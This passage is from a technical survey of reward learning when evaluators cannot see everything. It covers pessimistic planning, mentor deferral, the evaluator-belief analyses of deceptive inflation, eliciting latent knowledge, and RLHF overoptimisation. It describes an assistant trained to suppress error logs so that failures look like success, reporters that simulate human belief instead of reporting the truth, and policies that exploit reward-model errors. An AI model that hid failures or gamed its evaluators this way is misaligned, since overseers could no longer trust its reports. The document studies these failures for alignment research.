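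Kazemipour and colleagues propose that an agent should assume the worst about rewards it can never see. In their illustration, one path leads to a snake, another to gold bars, and a third to either a snake or a treasure chest worth more than the gold. The agent can never observe what the third path yields, so it assumes the snake and takes the gold, even if the chest is there.

An agent that assumed the worst from the start might never look for rewards that it could observe with some effort. The algorithm therefore alternates between episodes that try to observe new rewards and episodes that pursue the best policy under worst-case assumptions. In the observing episodes, it estimates how likely it still is to see a reward after $n$ failed attempts. The highest probability it considers plausible is

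$$\mu = 1 - e^{-\beta/n}$$

where $\beta$ sets the level of confidence. With $\beta$ at 3, ten failures leave a 26 per cent chance open, and a hundred leave 3 per cent.

Kazemipour and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the agent's policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best worst-case return at all but roughly

$$\frac{|S|\,|A|\,H}{\varepsilon^3(1-\gamma)^5\rho}$$

steps, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. Here $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, $H$ is the maximum length of an episode, and $\rho$ is the smallest non-zero probability of observing a reward. If the monitor shows rewards half as often, the bound doubles. Moving the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies it by 100,000, so it is not a practical forecast of training time. In tests on 48 small problems, the algorithm beat the previous best method on 43 and matched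 it on the other five. It relies on counting visits to each state, which is impossible when the robot hardly ever sees the same room twice.

Neural networks avoid the counting by generalising. Mohammedalamen and Bowling divided their room in half and showed the agent its rewards only on the left. Those rewards are compatible with any rule about plants on the right, so strictly the problem is unsolvable. The agent still watered plants about equally well on both sides, because its reward model gave similar predictions for similar plants.

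Cacti were then placed in the unmonitored half, where watering one lost a point. The agent watered the cacti about as often as the other plants, even though its input clearly distinguished the two. Nothing in the monitored half had trained the reward model to use that distinction.

In a further experiment, the monitored half contained cacti and the other half unfamiliar kinds of plant. A standard agent watered one of these kinds about four times an episode, though the number varied widely between runs. The researchers then trained 500 reward models from different random starting points and optimised policies against the lowest reward predicted by any model in a sample of ten. These policies watered that plant about a fifth as often as the standard agent did, and watered ordinary plants slightly more.

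### Asking about behaviour that has not happened

The robot could find out what the person thinks about vases before it touches one. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that invents short sequences of behaviour and asks a user to label each step good, neutral or unsafe. The system trains a reward model on the labels and uses the improved model to choose its next questions.

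It looks for four kinds of sequence. Some are ones on which several copies of the reward model disagree, and others simply differ from everything the user has labelled. The system also asks about behaviour with a very high predicted reward, which may reveal an exploit, and behaviour with a very low predicted reward, which shows whether the model has learned what is unsafe. For each kind it chooses the sequence $\tau$ that maximises

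$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau)$$

where $J$ measures how well the sequence serves the purpose, $p$ is its probability under a learned model of the world, and $\lambda$ controls how realistic the question must be. With a low $\lambda$, the robot might ask about a vase balanced on a ceiling lamp.

In a navigation test, the agent trained in one corner of a map and then started from the opposite corner, near a trap it had rarely encountered. When the evaluator had scored imagined positions, the reward model recognised every unsafe state and the agent never entered the trap. Methods that used scores only for behaviour in the training environment did not learn about any unsafe states, and their agents failed 75 per cent of the time.

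The users in these experiments were programs that knew the true reward, so they never misread a strange question. In a car-racing game, restricting the questions to feasible behaviour worked best. The system needed a model of the world before it could invent behaviour to ask about. The researchers built this model from random behaviour, which may lead to unsafe states, so a household robot would need another source of experience. Reddy and colleagues suggest safe demonstrations by experts.

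### Deferring to a mentor

Instead of asking for a score, an agent can ask somebody else to choose the action. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, give a formal version of the risk-averse agent that Cohen lists among the remedies for reward tampering. It keeps a probability distribution over models of the world and takes the most probable ones until together they account for more than a fraction $\beta$ of its belief. Call this set $\mathcal{M}^\beta$. When the agent acts for itself, it follows the policy

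$$\pi^\beta = \arg\max_\pi\;\min_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}^\beta} V^\pi_\nu$$

where $V^\pi_\nu$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ if model $\nu$ is right. A larger $\beta$ brings less probable models into the set and makes the agent more cautious.

To decide whether to defer, the agent draws one world model and one model of its mentor at random from its beliefs, and calculates the return $X$ that the mentor would get. It defers if $X$ exceeds its own worst-case return $Y$ by more than a random positive amount, or if $Y$ is 0. For example, if $X$ is 0.8, $Y$ is 0.4 and the random amount is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2, the agent defers with a probability of 20 per cent.

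Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's expected return eventually approaches or exceeds the mentor's, and that its probability of deferring to the mentor falls to zero. They also show that designers can set $\beta$ so that, with a probability as close to 1 as they like, the agent will never be the first to cause a given kind of event. The designers don't have to describe the event to the agent, but it must belong to a class of limited complexity that they chose when setting up the agent's models.

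These results assume that the true world and the mentor's true policy are among the agent's hypotheses, and that every reward the agent receives is above some positive minimum. The calculations are intractable in general. The protection lasts only until there is a precedent. For example, if the mentor breaks a vase, the theorem no longer rules out the agent breaking another.

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) do without a prior over worlds. Most theory of learning by trial and error aims for a low average loss, which is not enough when one mistake can be final. A 0.1 per cent risk of catastrophe in each room becomes a 63 per cent risk over 1,000 rooms. Plaut and colleagues therefore let $\mu_t$ be the probability of getting through step $t$ safely, and judge the agent by the product of these probabilities. The agent never observes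 the probabilities and learns only by asking a mentor, who shows it what to do in the current situation.

To learn anything about situations where it didn't ask, the agent has to be able to transfer the mentor's advice between similar ones. If $\pi^m(x)$ is the mentor's action in situation $x$, the assumption is

$$\big|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))\big| \le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

for some constant $L$. With $L$ at 0.5, borrowing advice from a situation at a distance of 0.02 changes the chance of safety by at most 1 percentage point.

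Even this assumption is not enough in general. In the worst case, an agent that asks less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even though its mentor could certainly have avoided one. Plaut and colleagues get a positive result by assuming that the mentor's policy belongs to a class that the agent knows and that is simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting, where no mistake is final. For some classes, the situations must also be random enough that an adversary can't choose each one exactly. Under these conditions, the agent's total extra risk compared with the mentor and the fraction of steps on which it asks both approach zero as the number of steps grows. This guarantee is only relative to the mentor, so the agent may still put an antique vase in the dishwasher if the mentor would.

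## Cases where the evaluator cannot see what matters

An evaluator who sees only a photograph of a room scores what she believes happened. She gives the same score whether the dirty clothes are in the laundry basket or under the sofa, because the two photographs look the same. This is called partial observability, a term often used when the agent, rather than the evaluator, can't see the whole situation.

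Suspicion doesn't help her tell the two rooms apart. Suppose she can give any score from 0 to 1, values a tidy room at 1 and hidden clothes at 0, and thinks that one in five clean-looking photographs hides something. She then gives both rooms 0.8. If the effort of proper tidying again subtracts 0.6 from the robot's total, the robot ends up with 0.2 for tidying and 0.8 for hiding. More suspicion lowers both figures equally. It also lowers the score of a clean-looking photograph relative to one that shows clothes on the floor, so it can affect whether the robot gains by hiding a mess it can't clear up.

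### Rewarding what looks good

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out what happens when an agent sees everything and its evaluator doesn't. Let $s$ be the full course of events, $o(s)$ what the evaluator observes of it, and $G(s)$ the value she would give it if she saw it all. After seeing $o$, she gives each possible course of events $s'$ a probability $B(s' \mid o)$. To her, the events then appear to be worth

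$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B\big(s' \mid o(s)\big)\,G(s')$$

The evaluator chooses between pairs of observations using the comparison formula from 2017, with these averages in place of the true totals. A standard reward model trained on enough of her choices learns $G_{\text{obs}}$, up to a constant, and the agent is then trained to maximise $G_{\text{obs}}$ instead of $G$. The two goals would coincide if she knew the agent's policy exactly and reasoned perfectly, because she could then work out the policy's average result without any observations.

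Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing the trained agent with the one that is best by the evaluator's true values. In deceptive inflation, the trained agent appears to do better than the best agent, and the evaluator overestimates its results by more, on average, than she does the best agent's. The definition doesn't require intent to deceive. In overjustification, the evaluator underestimates the trained agent's results by less than she does the best agent's, but the trained agent's results are worse. For example, a doctoral student who spends all of a weekly meeting describing last week's work keeps the supervisor well informed but leaves no time to plan the next step.

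The main theorem assumes that each course of events produces one definite observation. Under this assumption, an agent that only appears to be best always shows deceptive inflation, overjustification or both when compared with an agent that is actually best but doesn't appear to be.

### An installation that may have failed

In one of the paper's examples, an assistant installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, a package for running calculations on graphics cards. The drivers are worth 1. A successful CUDA installation adds 10 and a failed one subtracts 5. The assistant can also suppress error messages, and hiding a failure this way subtracts another 1.

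The person sees only the log. A successful CUDA installation appears in it whether or not the assistant hides errors, but a hidden failure leaves the same log as stopping after the drivers. Suppose the installation has a 50% chance of working, and that when the log doesn't mention CUDA, the person thinks there is a 50% chance of a hidden failure.

| Policy | Average true value | Average apparent value |
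|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 |
| Try CUDA and log any errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide any errors | 3 | 4.5 |

Hiding errors looks best to the evaluator because she thinks a silent log might mean the assistant stopped early. A hidden failure is worth −5, but she averages that with the 1 she would give an assistant that had stopped early, and arrives at −2. Training on her choices therefore teaches the assistant to hide errors, which is deceptive inflation. Logging errors would look better to her only if she thought the chance of a hidden failure was above five in six.

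A more suspicious evaluator can cause the opposite fault, overjustification. Suppose the CUDA installation has only a 10 per cent chance of working, and the evaluator is 90 per cent sure that a silent log hides a failure. The assistant should stop after installing the drivers, which is worth 1, but she values that at −4.4. Trying to install CUDA and logging the likely failure is worth −2.5, and she values it correctly. Training therefore favours attempting an installation that will probably fail, because she rates a logged failure above a silent log.

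### When the designer knows what the evaluator believes

A designer who knew what the evaluator believes when she sees each log could search for values that explain her choices given those beliefs. Lang and colleagues tested this with a simulated evaluator on four small problems where standard training had failed to find the best policy. Accounting for the evaluator's beliefs produced the best policy in three of them, though the researchers attributed one of these successes to luck because the feedback didn't determine the answer.

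In the problem where the method failed, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppresses errors, so the evaluator's choices reveal only the average value she places on those two outcomes. Suppose she values each at 11 and thinks they are equally likely when she sees a success. Values of 1 for a success with normal logging and 21 for a success with errors suppressed have the same average, so they predict the same choices, but an agent that adopted them would suppress errors.

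In general, a difference $D$ between two possible value functions leaves no trace in her choices if

$$\sum_{s} B(s \mid o)\,D(s) = 0 \quad \text{for every observation } o$$

Different value functions can fit an evaluator's choices equally well. Lang and colleagues call the set of differences between them that can arise from reward functions the ambiguity. Unlike potential shaping, this ambiguity can change which policy is best. Some of the value functions that fit the evaluator's choices even lead to worse behaviour than ignoring the limits on what she can see.

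When there is no ambiguity, a small error in the designer's account of her beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred values. But the designer still has to say how probable she would find every course of events after every possible log.

### Modelling what a person thinks she has seen

People rarely assign a probability to everything an AI might have done, so Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, suggest modelling the features a person thinks are present. They cite an experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball, and people watching on video approved of attempts where the hand was only in front of the ball. A learner with a model of the viewers' beliefs could attribute their approval to the grasp they thought they saw.

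A human belief model contains a list of features, the true amount $\lambda(\xi)$ of each feature in an outcome $\xi$, and the amount $\epsilon(o)$ that the person believes is present when she observes $o$. It can also restrict which values she might place on the features. If $R$ lists those values, then

$$\text{true value} = \lambda(\xi)\cdot R \qquad\qquad \text{her score} = \epsilon(o)\cdot R$$

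The learner works out $R$ from her scores and her beliefs, and then applies it to what really happened.

Suppose an evaluator reviews computer programs, and values working code at 2 and a security vulnerability at −5. She misses the vulnerability in one working program and gives it a 2. A learner that assumes she saw everything concludes that vulnerabilities don't matter. A learner that accounts for what she believed attributes the 2 to the working code and learns nothing about vulnerabilities, which could still have any value, even a large positive one. She then spots a vulnerability in another working program and gives it −3. The second learner can now infer that a vulnerability is worth −5 and correct the first program's score from 2 to −3.

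The ambiguity disappears if the true features of every possible outcome are a weighted sum of feature combinations that she has at some point believed she saw:

$$\lambda(\xi) = \sum_o Z_{\xi o}\,\epsilon(o)$$

for some weights $Z_{\xi o}$. Any kind of problem that can occur therefore has to be one that she sometimes thinks she sees, though she needn't be right. If she mistakes a shadow for clothes under the sofa and gives the room a 0, a robot that knows about her mistake can learn that she objects to clothes there.

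Background knowledge can also remove ambiguity. In another of Lang and Forré's examples, a hand moves around a two-by-two grid and presses a button, but the evaluator watches from below and can't tell which row the hand is in. Her scores determine the value of each press only if the learner assumes that rotated and mirrored scenes are worth the same.

### Borrowing a network's features

Nobody has a full list of the features a human evaluator uses. Lang and Forré therefore look for a belief model that covers the evaluator's, meaning it can reproduce every combination of true values and scores that her model allows. A covering model is at least as ambiguous as hers, but if it has no ambiguity, the learner can use it to recover her true values without knowing her model.

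They propose to build one from a large pretrained network, using the activity of its neurons as the features. This relies on evidence that many human concepts correspond to simple linear combinations of that activity. For the tidying robot, the designer would first give the network the photographs and fit a linear function of its activity to predict the person's scores. The designer would then give the network the robot's full sensor record, which includes the clothes under the sofa, and apply the same function to the resulting activity.

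For this to work, the network's features for a photograph have to match what the person believes about it. If the photograph lacks the information, the network may lack it too. But if the person sees a program in full and misunderstands it, the network's features have to reflect that misunderstanding. Lang and Forré suggest prompting the network to think like a typical evaluator, or using a less capable version from earlier in its training. They leave the experiments to others and consider this the most speculative part of the proposal, since a prompt might change the network's answers without changing its internal features.

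### A truthful reporter and a human simulator

The designer might instead ask the robot what is under the sofa. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano and colleagues study this approach using the example of an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. A network called the predictor takes a proposed series of actions and predicts what the security camera will show. People choose plans whose predicted video looks good, but such a plan could swap the diamond for a fake. To predict that video correctly, the predictor must have represented the swap in some form.

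The researchers therefore want to train a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People can answer reliably only in easy cases, where they can tell what happened. Training on those cases could produce either of two reporters.

The direct translator finds the diamond's location in the predictor's model of the world and puts it into human terms. The human simulator works out what a person watching the predicted video would conclude. Both fit the easy cases equally well, but when the plan involves a convincing fake, the translator answers that the diamond is gone and the simulator answers that it is still there. They correspond, respectively, to the world and opinion readings of a reward.

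Harder training questions would help if somebody knew the answers. For example, one person could operate the vault, try to fool the others and then label the video herself. A reporter that simulates an ordinary observer would get those cases wrong. But a reporter could also simulate an exceptionally thorough observer, who checks every trick that a human operator might have thought of. That reporter would match all of her labels and still miss a trick based on physics that no human understands. AI assistants could teach people some of that physics, but Christiano and colleagues doubt that the assistants could always teach everything the predictor has learned without using far more computation than its training did.

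### Why simplicity may favour the wrong reporter

In *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. At first, simplicity seems to favour a reporter that translates between the two models over one that simulates a person. The translator only has to locate a few human concepts in the predictor's model, whereas the simulator needs a whole model of how a person reasons.

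But the translator may get longer as the predictor grows, while the simulator stays the same length because its length depends on the person. If the predictor works with atoms, the translator has to define "a diamond in the room" in terms of atoms. Suppose the simulator takes a million bits to describe, while the translator takes 100,000 bits for a small predictor and 10 million for a very large one. A penalty on length selects the translator for the small predictor and the simulator for the large one.

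A penalty on computing time is somewhat more promising, because the translator can reuse the predictor's reasoning, while the simulator has to work out for itself what the person would conclude. If the training questions made that hard enough, honest translation might take less computing time. Christiano and colleagues leave this possibility open.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also considers penalising a reporter for waiting until the predictor has finished the video, because a reporter that simulates what a person will believe seems to need the finished video. But such a reporter can sometimes work out the person's belief earlier. For example, a robber might first make the camera show a safe diamond, and then steal the real one only if nobody can find out. Once the camera has been tampered with, the reporter can already answer that the diamond is safe, because the person will believe that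 whether or not the theft goes ahead.

In its 2022 follow-up, the Alignment Research Center considered rewarding reporters whose answers respond more to changes inside the predictor. A bad reporter could pass this test by treating the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers. It would use them to pick a situation that a person might think fits the video, and answer as if that situation were real. Its answers would vary with the predictor's state without revealing whether the diamond was there.

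These counterexamples come from a method that rejects a training strategy if it fails in even one conceivable case. They show that none of the strategies guarantees a truthful reporter, but they don't show how often real networks would learn to simulate people. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that training on easy questions would sometimes produce honest answers to hard ones.

### Telling the model who is judging

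Another approach, from *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026), is to describe the evaluator, including its weaknesses, in each training prompt. When the model is later used, the prompt describes a better evaluator instead.

In one test, a small language model was given a one-digit addition problem with a user's answer and had to judge whether the answer was right. Rejecting a wrong answer earned a reward of 1. Accepting it earned a reward equal to the evaluator's "suggestibility", which the prompt stated and which ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 in training. When the researchers tested the model with a stated suggestibility of zero, it wrongly accepted answers at an average rate of 21.6 per cent, compared with 47.9 per cent for models trained without evaluator descriptions in the prompt and 47.6 per cent for models trained with shuffled descriptions. In six of the nine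 runs, the model responded strongly to the description, while in the other three it kept the original model's tendency to agree with users.

In the other test, the researchers trained a model on politically slanted answers, each labelled with its slant, and then asked it for unbiased ones. Its answers were even-handed 64.8 per cent of the time, compared with 49.8 per cent after training without labels. The figure was 82 per cent before the model was trained on any slanted answers, so the labels prevented only about half of the decline.

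Both tests are easier than the problem of the hidden clothes. The small model could check the sums itself, and training had already rewarded it more for rejecting a wrong answer than for accepting one whenever the stated suggestibility was below 1. The tidying robot's designer could write "the evaluator sees one photograph" during training and "the evaluator searches the room" afterwards. But if nobody searched a room during training, the robot would never have received a lower score for hiding clothes.

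## Learned reward models and their uncertainty

A person would not have time to score millions of rooms, even if she could see under every sofa. Developers therefore often train an agent on scores from a reward model, which predicts her judgement. The agent learns to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly, including outputs unlike any she has judged. For language models, this procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

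### Fitting a reward model to choices

A reward model for a language model takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and returns a number $r(x,y)$. Developers fit it to people's choices between two responses to the same prompt, using the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns the difference between two rewards into the probability of each choice. Christiano and colleagues applied the same formula to video clips in 2017.

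Each recorded choice widens the chosen response's lead, with a weight equal to the probability the model gave the other response. The weight is 0.27 when the lead is 1 and below 0.01 when the lead is 5, at which point the pair has almost no further influence.

The formula uses only differences between rewards, so adding a constant to the reward of every response to one prompt leaves the fit unchanged, as Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?*. This is harmless with a single reward model, because the same response still scores highest. It matters when a designer takes the lowest score from several models, much as the choice of zero point mattered to the worst-case planner in inverse reward design. To address this, Eisenstein and colleagues add a small penalty that pulls the sum of the two rewards in each pair towards zero.

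A reward model can also misjudge how much better one response is than another. If everybody prefers the first response, a reward gap of 10 fits their choices slightly better than a gap of 5, even if the true gap is 1. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) observe in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* that learned rewards can be arbitrarily far from true rewards even when the Bradley-Terry fit is perfect. They suggest recording how strongly people prefer a response, as well as which one they prefer.

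### Training a policy against the predictions

The policy $\pi$ starts as a copy of a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the language model as it was before this stage. Training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $\hat r$ is the reward model's prediction. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the responses that the new policy gives. A policy that always gives a response which the reference policy gave once in 100 times has a divergence of $\log 100$, or 4.6. The best policy for this objective has a simple form:

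$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\hat r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Each extra point of predicted reward multiplies a response's odds by 2.7 when $\beta$ is 1 and by about 22,000 when $\beta$ is 0.1.

An example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has three responses with true values of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reference policy produces each of the first two 49 per cent of the time and the third 2 per cent of the time. The reward model puts a weight of 0.6 on true value and 0.4 on a misleading feature. If only the third response has that feature, the predicted rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64.

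| Policy | Share of the third response | Average predicted reward | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| $\beta$ = 1 | 2% | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| $\beta$ = 0.1 | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| $\beta$ = 0.05 | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| $\beta$ = 0.02 | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

At first the policy improves by giving the first response instead of the second, because the reward model ranks these two correctly. As the penalty weakens further, the policy moves to the third response, and the true value falls while the predicted reward continues to rise, which is called overoptimisation.

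### Why a low average error is not enough

The reference policy rarely produces the third response, so a large error on it barely affects the reward model's average error. More generally, suppose that for one prompt the reward model's average error on the training data is $\varepsilon$, and the rarest response makes up a fraction $p$ of those data. The model's error on that response can then be as large as $\varepsilon/p$.

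This also limits regret, the true reward a policy loses by picking the response with the highest predicted reward instead of the best one. The policy loses reward only if the model overrates the response it picks or underrates the best one, and those two errors together can't exceed $\varepsilon/p$. For a given set of responses and a given spread of data, a small enough error therefore guarantees low regret. But for any fixed error above zero, some spread of data makes this bound useless. With an average error of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, the policy can lose at most 0.1 if every response makes up at least 10 per cent of the data, but it can lose as much as 1 if some make up only 1 per cent. A language model can produce so many different responses that almost all of them have a share of the data close to zero.

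*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that optimisation can also concentrate on responses whose rewards the model greatly overestimates, so a model that is accurate on average may still produce a poor policy. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that the effect of an error grows exponentially as $\beta$ falls. Overestimating a response's reward by 0.5 multiplies its odds by 1.6 when $\beta$ is 1, and by 148 when $\beta$ is 0.1.

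Reward model errors matter much less when they don't affect the highest-scoring responses. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) compares reward models that are wrong about different parts of the quality range. A model that correctly ranked only the best 10 per cent of responses let the policy come close to the best possible result at moderate divergence from the reference policy. When the errors were among the highest-scoring responses, the policy looked acceptable at first but collapsed as it moved further from the reference.

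The KL penalty keeps the policy near responses that the reference policy already gave, but it doesn't correct the reward model's predictions. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a last-resort hedge for this reason. The paper also notes that some recent methods for training reasoning models omit the penalty, on the grounds that a large divergence is acceptable if it improves reasoning.

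### How far a policy can safely move

Measuring overoptimisation with people is expensive, because researchers need fresh judgements at every stage of training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a large "gold" reward model, whose scores counted as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 comparisons. They trained smaller proxy models on most of these, then optimised policies against the proxies.

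One method of optimisation was best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the gold score rose and fell as

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d)$$

The score peaks at $d = a/2b$, and at twice that distance the gain is back to zero. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, and it also predicted the results up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning replaces the second $d$ with $\log d$. Larger proxies had a smaller $b$, so their gold scores declined later. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A KL penalty had much the same effect on the gold score as stopping early.

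Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to responses that lie outside the proxy's training data. If longer answers are better throughout those data, a proxy may learn to reward length and keep rewarding it after the extra words stop helping. Their experiment treats the gold model as always right, so it can't show the effect of people's mistakes, such as approving a room with clothes under the sofa.

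Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, work out how the safe distance depends on the amount of data. In their model, the true rewards of different responses are independent draws from a Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a divergence of at most $K$, no policy can gain more true reward than

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

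Here $p$ is the fraction of all responses relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ passes the logarithm, moving further from the reference policy can't raise this limit. Doubling the number of comparisons adds at most 0.7 to the useful divergence.

They tested the prediction with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, using between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Over that range, $\sqrt{\log M}$ rises by only 40 per cent. $\sqrt{\log M}$ accounted for 95 to 99 per cent of the variation in the best gold score, while $\sqrt M$ accounted for at most about 80 per cent. $\log M$ did nearly as well as $\sqrt{\log M}$, so the experiments support slow growth more firmly than this exact formula. They selected or reweighted existing responses and did not train a policy, and no people took part.

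### A pessimistic reward

A KL penalty treats every unusual response alike, whether or not the reward model's prediction is well supported. An alternative is to have the model predict a distribution over possible rewards and to lower the predictions that are most uncertain. The usual method is to train several reward models, called an ensemble, and measure how much their scores differ.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive how much to subtract. They imagine an adversary who replaces the distribution $p$ with a less favourable one, $Q$, and pays for the change in KL divergence. The pessimistic reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

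$$\tilde r = \min_Q\Big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p)\Big\}$$

Let $Q^*$ be the distribution proportional to $p(r)\,e^{-r/\beta}$, which shifts probability towards low rewards. Substituting it in gives, for every $Q$,

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p) = \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,Q^*) - \beta\log\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero when the two distributions are equal. The adversary therefore does best with $Q = Q^*$, which leaves

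$$\tilde r = -\beta\log\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

If $p$ is Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the expectation is $\exp(-\mu/\beta + \sigma^2/2\beta^2)$, so

$$\tilde r = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}$$

For example, one response might have a mean predicted reward of 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and another a mean of 2.6 with a standard deviation of 1.5. With $\beta$ at 1, the pessimistic reward is 2.0 − 0.125 = 1.875 for the first and 2.6 − 1.125 = 1.475 for the second, so their order reverses. If the reference policy gave each response half the time, training on the means would raise the second to 65 per cent, while training on the pessimistic rewards would raise the first to 60 per cent. The order reverses at any $\beta$ below 1.67.

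Two common ways of combining an ensemble are limiting cases of the exact formula. If eight of ten reward models score a response 3 and the other two score it 0, the mean is 2.4.

| $\beta$ | Exact pessimistic reward | Gaussian version |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.32 | 2.32 |
| 1 | 1.43 | 1.60 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | −5.60 |

As $\beta$ grows, the exact reward approaches the mean score in the ensemble, and as $\beta$ shrinks it approaches the lowest. The Gaussian version also approaches the mean as $\beta$ grows, but it doesn't converge to the lowest score as $\beta$ shrinks. At a $\beta$ of 0.1, it is far below every score in the ensemble.

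### Is pessimism justified?

Hahami and colleagues also derive a formula with the signs reversed, which adds $\sigma^2/2\beta$ for a Gaussian. They get it by averaging over the uncertain reward in a Bayesian account of the policy, without an adversary, so probability theory alone doesn't require pessimism.

The strongest reason for lowering uncertain predictions is that high predictions tend to be overestimates. Suppose true rewards have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the 2.0 and 2.6 in the example are raw predictions with the errors given there. Gao and colleagues use a formula that multiplies each prediction by the variance of the true reward divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the error. The expected true rewards are then 1.6 and 0.8, so an ideal reasoner who only cares about the average would also prefer the first response. But if 2.0 and 2.6 already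 include this correction, the second response is better on average, and choosing the first out of caution gives up 0.6 of expected reward.

Hahami and colleagues use the same $\beta$ for the adversary's penalty and the policy's KL penalty, but acknowledge that the two could differ. Their paper contains no experiments. The formula also depends on a good estimate of the variance, and with five reward models the typical error in that estimate is about 71 per cent. If the ensemble underestimated the second response's variance by that much, that response's pessimistic reward would be 2.27, and it would again rank above the first.

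A designer can also build in pessimism without training a reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) treats $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ as the reward and fits the policy directly to people's choices. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) split the comparisons into separate subsets and train a policy on each. They then favour responses that all of these policies give a reasonable probability. For problems with a finite number of prompts and responses, they prove that the resulting policy competes with any policy whose responses the data cover well, even if the data cover other policies badly. The method also beat ordinary DPO on language models with 7 to 34 billion parameters.

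### Errors that the whole ensemble shares

Disagreement between reward models is a useful warning when they make different mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, with five fine-tuning runs from each of five pretraining runs. On held-out comparisons of summaries, models of the same size were almost equally accurate, with a standard deviation below one percentage point. But when two models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 summaries, they chose different ones more than half the time.

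Ensembles of five reward models did better than single models, especially when the members came from different pretraining runs. But the policies still exploited errors that all five members shared. Summaries became too long when rewarded for quality and too short when rewarded for factual accuracy, and a chatbot overused formulaic answers. If every member scores a bad response 3.0, the variance is zero, so the pessimistic reward is also 3.0 at any $\beta$. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that adding more members of the same kind doesn't remove shared errors, because a policy trained on the members' average approaches the policy that their shared bias would produce.

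Afrin and Shihab (2026) show in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that scores alone can't reveal an error shared by every judge. Suppose five judges see the photograph of the room with clothes under the sofa, and each gives it a 1. The correct score might be 1, making every judge right, or 0, making every judge wrong by 1. In both cases the scores are the same and the judges agree. Telling these cases apart requires outside evidence, such as a look under the sofa, or an assumption about how the judges err.

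Correlated errors also reduce the value of a large panel. If the errors of $J$ judges have equal variance and an average correlation of $\rho$, averaging reduces the variance only as much as a panel of

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

independent judges would. At a correlation of 0.5, five judges are worth 1.67 independent ones, and no number of judges is worth more than 2. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests with real models, a panel of four was worth about 1.5.

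They also tested all 31 panels that can be formed from five judges. A small language model wrote 32 candidate answers to each of 320 school mathematics problems, and each answer could be checked exactly. On the 120 problems reserved for the final test, averaging all five judges' scores picked a correct answer 10 per cent of the time. A perfect selector would have reached 36.7 per cent. The full panel beat single judges by 2.8 percentage points on average, and its scores overstated quality by less. None of the more elaborate ways of combining scores clearly picked better answers than the plain average. These gains are modest and come from a single task, on which the model that wrote the answers was right only 3 per cent of the time.

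Afrin and Shihab also propose a statistical guarantee on how much quality a search can lose, using two outside measures of quality. The guarantee was too loose to be informative with their 80 pairs of answers, and they estimate that a useful version would need about 100,000 pairs.

### Caution in one stage and exploitation in the next

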